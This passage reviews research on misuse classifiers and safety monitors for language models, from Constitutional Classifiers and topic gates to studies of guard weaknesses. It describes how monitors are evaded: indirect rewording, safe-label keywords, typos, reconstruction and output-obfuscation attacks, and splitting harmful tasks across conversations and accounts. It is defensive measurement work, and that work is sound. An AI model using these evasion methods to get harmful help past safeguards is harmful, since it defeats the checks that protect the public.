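A topic gate leaves the harder decision, which requests within a topic to allow, to whatever comes after it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built for Anthropic to make this decision. They start from a "constitution", a set of written rules that lists both permitted and forbidden requests. In the paper's example on chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes acquiring,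 purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. All of these requests are about chemistry, so a classifier that used only the topic would have to treat them all the same.

The researchers turn the rules into training data in several steps. A language model without safety training writes requests covering both lists, then answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which could teach a filter the refusal shortcut described earlier. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and put them into known jailbreak styles, without changing the meaning. They also add new attacks written by a model and a large amount of harmless text from contractors. If harmless requests go through the same changes as harmful ones, a filter can no longer reliably treat jailbreak wording as a sign of harm, which is the shortcut BELLS found in commercial products. Sharma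 and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

The researchers trained two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads the model's answer as it is written and predicts after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the prediction crosses a threshold, the answer stops. Because this check runs during writing, the user does not have to wait for a check of the full text. The output classifier never reads the question, so an answer in a private code could appear harmless. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code. Anthropic later built an exchange classifier that reads the question and answer together.

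To test the system, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. They had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got answers with similar detail to that model's on more than six. Attackers did extract some harmful information, so the result applies only to universal jailbreaks.

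The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then trained improved classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a new constitution for chemical weapons. The improved system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, although they are often quoted alongside the improved system's low refusal rate. The evidence for the improved system's robustness comes from an automated test.

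### Is a topic gate enough for the worst risks?

A defender worried about only a few catastrophic harms might reasonably prefer a topic gate to a more elaborate filter, most obviously because it costs less. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* pointed out that having a model monitor itself on every request roughly doubles the computing bill. With a gate, only the messages it flags as biology reach the slower reasoning monitor. Their share of traffic equals the share that concerns biology, multiplied by the gate's recall and divided by its precision. If 2% of messages concerned biology, then at the recall (0.960) and precision (0.737) OpenAI reports, 0.02 × 0.960 / 0.737, or 2.6%, of messages would reach the reasoning monitor. Even if monitoring a message cost as much as answering it, the monitor would add only 2.6% to the bill, plus the small cost of the gate.

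The argument that filters are sufficient is that a long project requires many harmful requests, so a filter can stop it without being very accurate. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months, and it bans users it catches. If each harmful request had a 20% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row would pass would be about one in ten million. Tests on GPT-5 give this argument some support. In a public competition, attackers submitted 277 reports of successful jailbreaks of the model. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, and that the other two were grading errors.

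The assumption that each request is caught independently is weak, because an attacker who finds a change that leaves the checked property intact can use it again on the next request. Ten requests then pass almost as easily as one. Universal jailbreaks work this way in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one for GPT-5 that got past every layer, though OpenAI notes that developing it in normal use would have triggered many alarms and eventually a ban. In cybersecurity, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It found more in every round of tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours and with privileged information about the safeguards, and OpenAI worked to fix the specific methods the institute reported. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own searches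 found some, which it then mitigated. The published accounts don't show how often the topical classifier was the stage that failed.

Nobody uses a topic filter alone, because one that blocked all biology would stop students and vaccine researchers, and one that blocked all cybersecurity would stop the people who repair software. Deciding which requests within a topic to refuse is difficult even for the whole system. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

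A topic gate is thus a good way to save money on a narrow risk, provided that a better monitor makes the decision and that dangerous content reliably looks like its topic. The published 96.0% does not establish the second condition, because it was measured on ordinary writing about biology. A defender needs to know the gate's recall on harmful biology deliberately disguised as another subject, which could be far lower.

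## Do misuse classifiers react to harm or to blunt wording?

People can ask for the same harmful help bluntly or by implication. If a monitor's verdict depends on how plainly a request states its aim, softer wording can get the request past it without a jailbreak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured the effect of wording by rephrasing requests while keeping their aim the same. A missed request does little damage if the protected model refuses it anyway, so Karne also measured recall separately on requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

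### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. One version is the original wording, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and a second one then checked that each new version asked for the same thing in the same detail, and that explicitness rose by at least two points out of ten from each version to the next.

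Two people independently reviewed 100 of these sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They matched the full intended order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore well supported, but the contrast between direct and blunt wording is weak.

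The sample has two other limits. Only 14 of the 647 originals were indirect, so nearly all the indirect text is in one language model's style. That model also refused to reword 29 requests, mostly about biology, and Karne dropped them, so the results provide little evidence about the biological risks that topic gates are meant to catch.

The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Seven monitors then scored the same requests:

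- four guard models that read only the text of the request (Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard);
- two activation probes trained on Gemma's activations, a linear one that reads the last token of the request and an "attention" probe that learns which tokens to weight;
- Latent Guard, which compares the activations at the last token of the request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

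Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats, and used that threshold for all three wordings.

### Softer wording brings more answers and fewer alarms

Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). All seven monitors flagged fewer requests as the wording got softer. The last column of the table covers the 344 "flipped" requests, which Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. A flipped request leaks if the monitor passes it in the softer wording that Gemma answered.

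| Monitor | Flagged: indirect | Flagged: direct | Flagged: blunt | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests | Leaks (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
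| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Llama Guard 3 caught refused indirect requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict, the ratio was only 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3), though it was 2.0 on direct requests. The scores from gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise changed some verdicts between runs, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

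The refused requests may be more severe than the answered ones, which could explain a difference in recall between them. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by factors from 1.13 to 1.88. The flipped requests mostly avoid this problem because each is compared with itself. Results were similar for a second protected model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard passed 195 of that model's 470 flipped requests.

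Loosening the threshold helps some monitors much more than others. At a false-positive rate of 10%, which few services could tolerate, WildGuard's leaks fell from 177 to 39, but Llama Guard 3's fell only from 321 to 272.

### Why the usual score hides the gap

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On indirect requests, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 22% of the requests Gemma answered.

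AUROC also equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor that runs at a 1% false-positive rate uses only the first hundredth of that range. If it caught nothing up to that rate and everything above it, its AUROC would be 0.99.

Pooling hides the gap further. If w is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(answered) + (1 − w) × AUROC(refused).

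Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so w is 0.093. A monitor that ranked the refused requests perfectly and the answered ones no better than chance would score 0.907 + 0.093 × 0.5, or about 0.95.

Other monitors show the same mismatch between AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor of language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of 64% when its threshold allowed 5% false positives. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. Their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

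### Is a softer request a milder one?

If someone who asks indirectly is asking for less, the model and the monitors are right to be less strict. To address this objection, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened one. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%). Two people also graded 200 of the answers, without being told that the model might have seen other wording. One labelled 198 answers and rated all of them harmful, and the other rated 194 of the 200 harmful.

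This is a good reply to the claim that the model gave away less, but it doesn't fully answer the related objection that indirect wording is weaker evidence about the person asking. Karne holds the aim fixed by design, but a monitor has only the text, and a novelist or a worried relative is presumably more likely to write the indirect version than the blunt one. Some drop in the monitor's score is therefore reasonable, and how much depends on what the monitor is for. If it should stop dangerous information from reaching anyone, the asker's motives matter little and the drop is an error.

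In some settings, people can also recognize harmful intent when it is only implied. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested instructions to robots with harm stated at three levels of explicitness. People identified the harmful intent in 82% of the most indirect instructions, yet at the two less explicit levels, between 66% and 97% of harmful runs ended with the task done and no alarm. One of the robot models completed over 95% of the tasks whatever the stated intent, so it could not be relied on to refuse harmful instructions that the monitor missed.

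All of Karne's monitors check the request before the model answers. A filter that reads the answer might do better, because a softly worded question can still produce an answer with openly dangerous details. Karne didn't test this, so the results don't measure the miss rate of a system that checks both the request and the answer.

### Inside the model and the guard

Karne looked for the cause in the model's activations, which form a long list of numbers at any one point in the model. Subtracting the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, and a new request's "harm reading" is its position along that direction. Karne expressed readings in standard deviations (SD) of the harmless prompts.

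Inside Gemma, refused requests averaged +4.9 SD when worded bluntly and +3.1 SD when worded indirectly. Answered requests averaged between +1.2 and +1.5 SD at every level of wording. When Gemma refused the blunt version of a request but answered a reworded one, the score fell by 3.8 SD on average between the two. Latent Guard's threshold is +2.1 SD on the same scale, so it passes most of the requests Gemma answers.

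Qwen3Guard is a separate model, but its harm reading also fell as wording softened, by 2.1 SD for the flipped requests. This reading explains only part of the guard's behaviour, since a threshold on it alone would catch 13% of the answered indirect requests, half as many as the guard's verdicts catch.

Karne tested whether explicitness itself changes the verdict by steering Qwen3Guard, which means changing its activations while leaving the text alone. The steering direction was the average shift in activations from a request's indirect version to its blunt one, computed on half of the requests. Karne added this direction to the activations for answered indirect requests from the other half. A full step is as large as the average shift.

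| Direction added | Flagged with no push | A fifth of a step | Half a step | A full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, from harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of equal size | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random control shows that not every disturbance triggers the guard. With the harm direction removed, the push barely changed the harm reading but still raised the flag rate, so explicitness affects the verdict partly in ways that don't depend on the harm reading. In the control that used a direction from harmless requests, a full step raised the harm reading by 3.8 SD, so what Karne calls a harm reading is evidently in part a measure of bluntness.

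The test does not prove that the guard ignores harm. It covers one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing a single direction cannot remove all information about harm from the activations. The pushed activations may also not match any text that a person would write. Bluntness matters far less on real harmless text. At the same threshold, unmodified Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% in indirect wording. It flagged 0.4% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that contain a harm word, such as how to kill a computer process. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to react to plainly stated harm, and plain wording or an alarming word alone is usually not enough to trigger it.

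*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) examines whether Karne's explanation holds for monitors that read activations. It tests 38 such monitors on 15 open models, comparing pairs of models on prompts that one model refused and the other answered. A monitor's score should be much the same in both models if it reflects the request, but should follow each model's own refusals if it reflects the model's decision. The paper measures this link to the model's decision on a scale where 0 means no link and the model's own probability of opening with a refusal scores 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.04 when it read the end of the request and 0.23 when it read the last position before the reply.

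Karne's account fits a monitor that reads the end of the request, where a judgment of the wording seems to drive the score. A monitor placed just before the reply misses softly worded requests for a simpler reason: it copies the model's decision to answer them. Such a monitor can still be useful. At the same false-alarm rate, Latent Guard in this position caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. Part of that gain is an artefact, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss other refusals. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help.

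At the end of the request, Latent Guard did worse than a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same examples (median AUROC 0.65 against 0.75). Small trained probes did better than the word-frequency classifier, but they only matched classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which don't use the protected model's activations. Access to the model's internals therefore added little independent information about harm, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

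### Why a second monitor recovered little

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor in the pair flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair (WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard) missed 108 flipped requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that same rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

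When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair leaked 163, and all seven monitors together leaked 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores, instead of flagging a prompt when either monitor did, reduced leaks for 13 pairs. Only the pair of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard beat the best single monitor this way, with 133 leaks.

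Karne attributes this to a blind spot that the monitors share, but the numbers support a slightly different explanation. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent, though the excess was small. Even with independent misses, the best pair would be expected to leak 149 requests, which is also barely better than 153. The larger problem is that every monitor is weak on softly worded requests in general, and sharing the false-alarm budget forces each one to use a stricter threshold for flagging. A second monitor would help more if it were strong on these requests, even if its errors overlapped somewhat with the first one's.

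*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about shared blind spots. Its seven jailbreak defences did not fail independently, but no pair agreed measurably more than two runs of the same attack on an undefended model. Much of the overlap may reflect which harmful answers are easy to get out of the model. The paper also found that estimates based on separate tests of each defence were too low for the combined stack, which wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests rather than the predicted 60%.

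### Keywords, paraphrase and typos

Guards depend on other features of wording besides explicitness. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands. The question mark and the words "what", "how" and "can" are among the five items most strongly tied to the safe label. When the researchers gave guards meaningless strings of words tied to the harmful label, false alarms rose with the number of words. Adding words tied to the safe label helped some harmful prompts get past the guards. Of 683 such prompts, at most about 20 got past WildGuard and 135 got past another guard, NemoGuard.

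Tasawong and colleagues then tried to reduce the keywords' influence. They shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. This raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Recall fell because the keywords were informative and WildGuard had no better signal to replace them.

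Probes appear to rely on vocabulary more than guards do. Wang and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the data where their probes did well. Their probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, while the four guards in Karne's study flagged at most 4%. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words cut probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the probes now ranked most harmful prompts below harmless ones. Guard developers are also aware of the problem, and *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a small, fast guard, lists reducing sensitivity to harmless trigger words as future work.

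Typing errors hurt some probes for a different reason. David and colleagues found that a typo changes the activations sharply at the affected word, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. They cut the loss of recall from 12 points to 0.6 by adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activations there. Training the probe on messages with typos still left a loss of 3.7 points, so the reading position was a bigger problem here than what the probe had learned.

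Two studies of paraphrase seem to conflict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased model answers and scored them with six guards. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict to safe, while fewer than 1% of those confidently rated safe changed. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that typos, changes of style and human paraphrase hardly affected general-purpose guards. Each changed its verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in a placebo comparison. Translation had a larger effect on every guard that reacted at all.

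The two studies used different guards and texts, and Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as changed if any one of several paraphrases altered the verdict, which produces higher figures. Neither result conflicts with Karne's, because an ordinary paraphrase is usually about as explicit about its aim as the original. A guard can therefore give consistent verdicts across paraphrases and still fail when explicitness changes. A defender who tests only random rewordings could easily miss this failure.

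### What the training data taught the guard

Karne then tried to remove the dependence by training Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests, and kept 197 for testing. After each kind of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The second column below gives recall on the test requests that Gemma answers in indirect wording, and the last column gives average recall on 24 outside sets of harmful prompts.

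| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest questions flagged | Recall on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
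| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus generic hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the harmful rewrites alone nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard began flagging 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. Indirect text had appeared in training only with the label "unsafe", so the guard treated indirectness as a sign of harm. When Karne also rewrote harmless prompts in three wordings, this error rate fell to 1.1% and recall stayed high.

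The remaining problem was vocabulary. All the trained versions flagged more XSTest questions than the untouched guard, including the version trained only on original wording, so the rewrites were not the cause. Developers usually treat such false alarms with hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. They reduced XSTest false alarms by only about a point and cancelled the whole gain on the outside sets. Recall on requests framed as persuasion fell from 36% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts are indirect, close to harmful subjects and all labelled safe, so the guard learned to treat that way of writing as safe. They also cut recall on answered indirect requests to 4% when added to the version trained on original wording, which had no harmful indirect examples to counteract them.

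Karne generalises from these results that a style becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. The refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues traced to a guard's training data fits this rule, because refusals of harmful prompts in that data were always labelled harmless. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes the same fault in defences against prompt injection. The training data for these defences lacks harmless text that looks like an attack, so training never penalises them for rejecting it.

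The rule also helps check proposed repairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each type of harmful request with harmless ones that share its topic and much of its vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. These purposes come from nine angles, such as history, journalism or law. The pairing stops topic and vocabulary from predicting the label. But if requests with a journalistic angle were nearly always safe in training, the guard could learn to treat that angle as a sign of safety. Its training data does include harmful requests in deceptive framings, which may prevent this. Reward-model developers use a related method when they train on counterfactual answers.

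Pinneri and Louizos instead trained guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, without new labels. This cut verdict changes between paraphrases by 45% to 81%. Training towards the average score led some guards to rate nearly everything as safe, which made them very consistent but less accurate. A more cautious target avoided this. Because the training relies on the guard's existing verdicts, it may work poorly when a guard already misses most of the softly worded versions.

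Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of components inside each guard that carried the refusal shortcut, without retraining the guard. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss elsewhere. The method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

Karne's best compromise, the last row of the table, adds harmless requests that contain harm words, again in three wordings. It also penalises the guard when its scores on harmless text drift from the untouched guard's. XSTest false alarms fell to 4.8%, still twelve times the untouched guard's rate, and recall on persuasion framings was 13 points lower than without these additions. On Llama Guard 3, the same method raised recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 90% but left XSTest false alarms at 13%.

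The recall figures for indirect requests probably overstate the method's performance, because the same language model wrote the training and test versions. The outside sets are a harder test, and the gain there depends on which false alarms a defender counts. With its threshold loosened to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the original Qwen3Guard reached 62% recall on the outside sets and flagged 8.0% of XSTest. Karne's best compromise reached 60% recall and flagged 8.6% of XSTest, but flagged only 2% of ordinary prompts. A general chat service would clearly prefer the trained guard, but a service whose users often write about killing processes or attacking opponents in games would gain much less from it.

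## What is missed when a monitor reads messages one at a time, or reads text instead of actions?

The monitors in Karne's study judged one request at a time. Further training helped, but it can't help when the request doesn't contain the harm. A question and its answer may be harmful only together, several innocent requests may add up to a crime, and an agent that reads a hostile instruction may or may not act on it. In these cases, a monitor is limited more by what it reads and judges than by how well it has learned.

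### Reading the question and the answer together

Many services run one filter on the user's message and another on the model's answer, so neither filter receives both. Suppose someone asks whether two products are safe to mix, and the model replies "Yes, go ahead." The question is harmless, because the model might correctly say no. The reply is harmless if the products are two paints, but dangerous if they are cleaners that give off a toxic gas together. If a service must allow a question with some answers, and an answer after some questions, then it also allows that question followed by that answer, even when the combination is dangerous.

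The first Constitutional Classifiers checked questions and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues describe two classes of attack that exploited this. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material, and the model puts it back together. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it can be understood only alongside the question. The disguises usually make the model less capable. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

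Their remedy, the exchange classifier, reads the question and checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. The researchers used their input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, without training it specially for this task, and gave it the answer as well as the question. Running the filters took about 50% more compute because the exchange classifier replaced a smaller model that had read the answers.

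Paid attackers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

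The rate fell by about half, but two events are weak evidence. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though the researchers expect this to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

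### Making it affordable

Sharma and colleagues then built two systems that use less compute and also read the whole exchange. The first is a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Like OpenAI's topic gate, the small classifier can tolerate many false alarms, but it looks for harmful exchanges rather than a topic.

The final system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe on the protected model. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the final decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores.

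| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three systems that read questions and answers together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference this large from the separate filters would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. This is better evidence than the first comparison, but the later systems also used newer classifiers, different rewards and some new questions. The argument about combinations of questions and answers is a stronger reason to read the two together than any of these counts.

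The final system flagged 0.05% of a month's real traffic in a trial that scored the traffic in the background. The paper compares this with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But the researchers' newer version of the separate filters refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they changed what the classifiers read. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. Its main advantage is that it uses over 40 times less compute.

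Combining the probe with the external classifier also worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks. Karne gained little from pairing monitors, but all of them were weak on the requests in question. Here the probe and the classifier were both strong, and their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The programme also produced no attack on the cascade that drew nearly fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty results are therefore a poor guide to what the most determined attackers can do.

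### Harm spread over a conversation

In a decomposition attack, every exchange can be harmless on its own, so a monitor that reads each question together with its answer can still miss the attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed three guard models the separate steps of harmful agent tasks, and the guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the steps harmless. These labels are arguably correct, since other people make the same requests for ordinary reasons.

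Instead of reading messages one at a time, a monitor could read the conversation so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2025. After each request, a language model reads all the user's requests up to that point and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The monitor stops the conversation once the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested ten models. A small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost. Mixing unrelated harmless tasks into the requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

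Pramod and colleagues reused these tasks to test newer monitors on agents. In one comparison, they asked each monitor how harmful the agent's current action was, showing it either the current message alone or the whole conversation. Seeing the whole conversation raised AUROC for all nine models, by 0.023 to 0.066. The gains are modest partly because the single-message monitor already scored about 0.9. Many of the agents took openly harmful steps well before the final one, so these tasks were easier to monitor than ones in which every step is innocent.

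Rereading the whole conversation at every step takes a lot of computation. If a conversation has 30 messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 messages. A monitor that rereads the conversation after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465, or 15.5 times as many. Checking only the agent's messages reduces the computation, as does storing the monitor's computation for text it has already read. Longer reasoning is a less reliable way to use extra computation to improve detection. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output at least 38 times as long, but it raised AUROC by only 0.013 to 0.036 on Gemma 4 and lowered it slightly on Qwen3.6.

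### Harm spread over conversations and accounts

A user can also open a new conversation for each step of a harmful task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that follows the user instead of the conversation. They first trained a guard model, Llama Guard 3, on examples of the attack, but its AUROC was only 0.76 on single steps, compared with 0.89 on jailbreaks.

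If a monitor reads only a user's most recent messages, a run of harmless questions soon displaces the earlier steps it needs to see. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, as scored by the trained guard, and had a model judge them together. If it judged the user harmful, the service would refuse that user's later requests. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard as judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, so using the history seems to require a capable model.

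False positives still increased sharply when harmful users also asked many harmless questions. One likely reason is that the guard chooses the 30 messages by assessing each one on its own, so the monitor keeps some of the weakness it was meant to fix. A step that looks innocent alone may never reach the judge, because enough slightly more suspicious messages fill the list.

It also assumes that each user keeps one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that if the service can't link accounts, a monitor can't distinguish one person using several accounts from several unrelated users. For example, three accounts might each request one part of a harmful program. One person may control all three and combine the answers elsewhere, or the accounts may belong to strangers who never meet. If every message, account name and time is the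 same in both cases, any monitor must treat them alike. Using a better language model or analyzing the answers or activations doesn't help, because the results still derive from the same record.

The cost of protection can then be calculated. Suppose that for each step of an attack there is one harmless user who wants the same thing, and that nothing in the record tells the two requests apart. To stop the attack, the defender has to block at least one step, which means blocking the harmless request too. Sun and colleagues' main test set has 91 harmful programming tasks with 365 steps. With one matching harmless request per step, stopping all the tasks means refusing 91 of 365 harmless requests, or 24.9%. If the defender can afford to refuse only B harmless requests, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is

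1 − B / 91.

A limit of 1% allows B = 3.65 refusals on average, and 96% of attacks still succeed.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on real text, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They set a refusal limit of 1% for these requests and 0.5% for unrelated traffic. The best practical defence within both limits was a cumulative monitor adapted from Chen and colleagues' design, and 97.6% of attacks succeeded against it. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every defence that stayed within the limits, and all attacks succeeded when the attacker could try each step twice.

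The clearest result comes from a defence with perfect information about what each request provides. When it kept a separate tally for each account, it stopped no attacks, because every attack request came from a new account. A single tally for all users stopped every attack but also refused 22% of the matching harmless requests. These errors arose because the defence had no information about who would combine the answers.

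These figures depend on how many harmless people want the same help as attackers. When Sun and colleagues kept only one matching harmless request for each attack request, the cumulative monitor cut attackers' success rate on unfamiliar tasks to 40%, or 84% when they could make five attempts. Monitoring should therefore work better for rare, specialised requests than for everyday programming. It also works better when harmless users keep recognisable accounts and attackers arrive as newcomers. A rule against newcomers can then stop every first attempt while refusing only 0.8% of the harmless requests, but attackers who make sixteen attempts still succeed 92% of the time.

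Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need something from outside the record, such as reliable identity checks, a real cost for opening an account, or limits on what users can do with the answers. Each of these makes the service less open or less private. The researchers used synthetic tasks and have no data on how often real attackers work this way.

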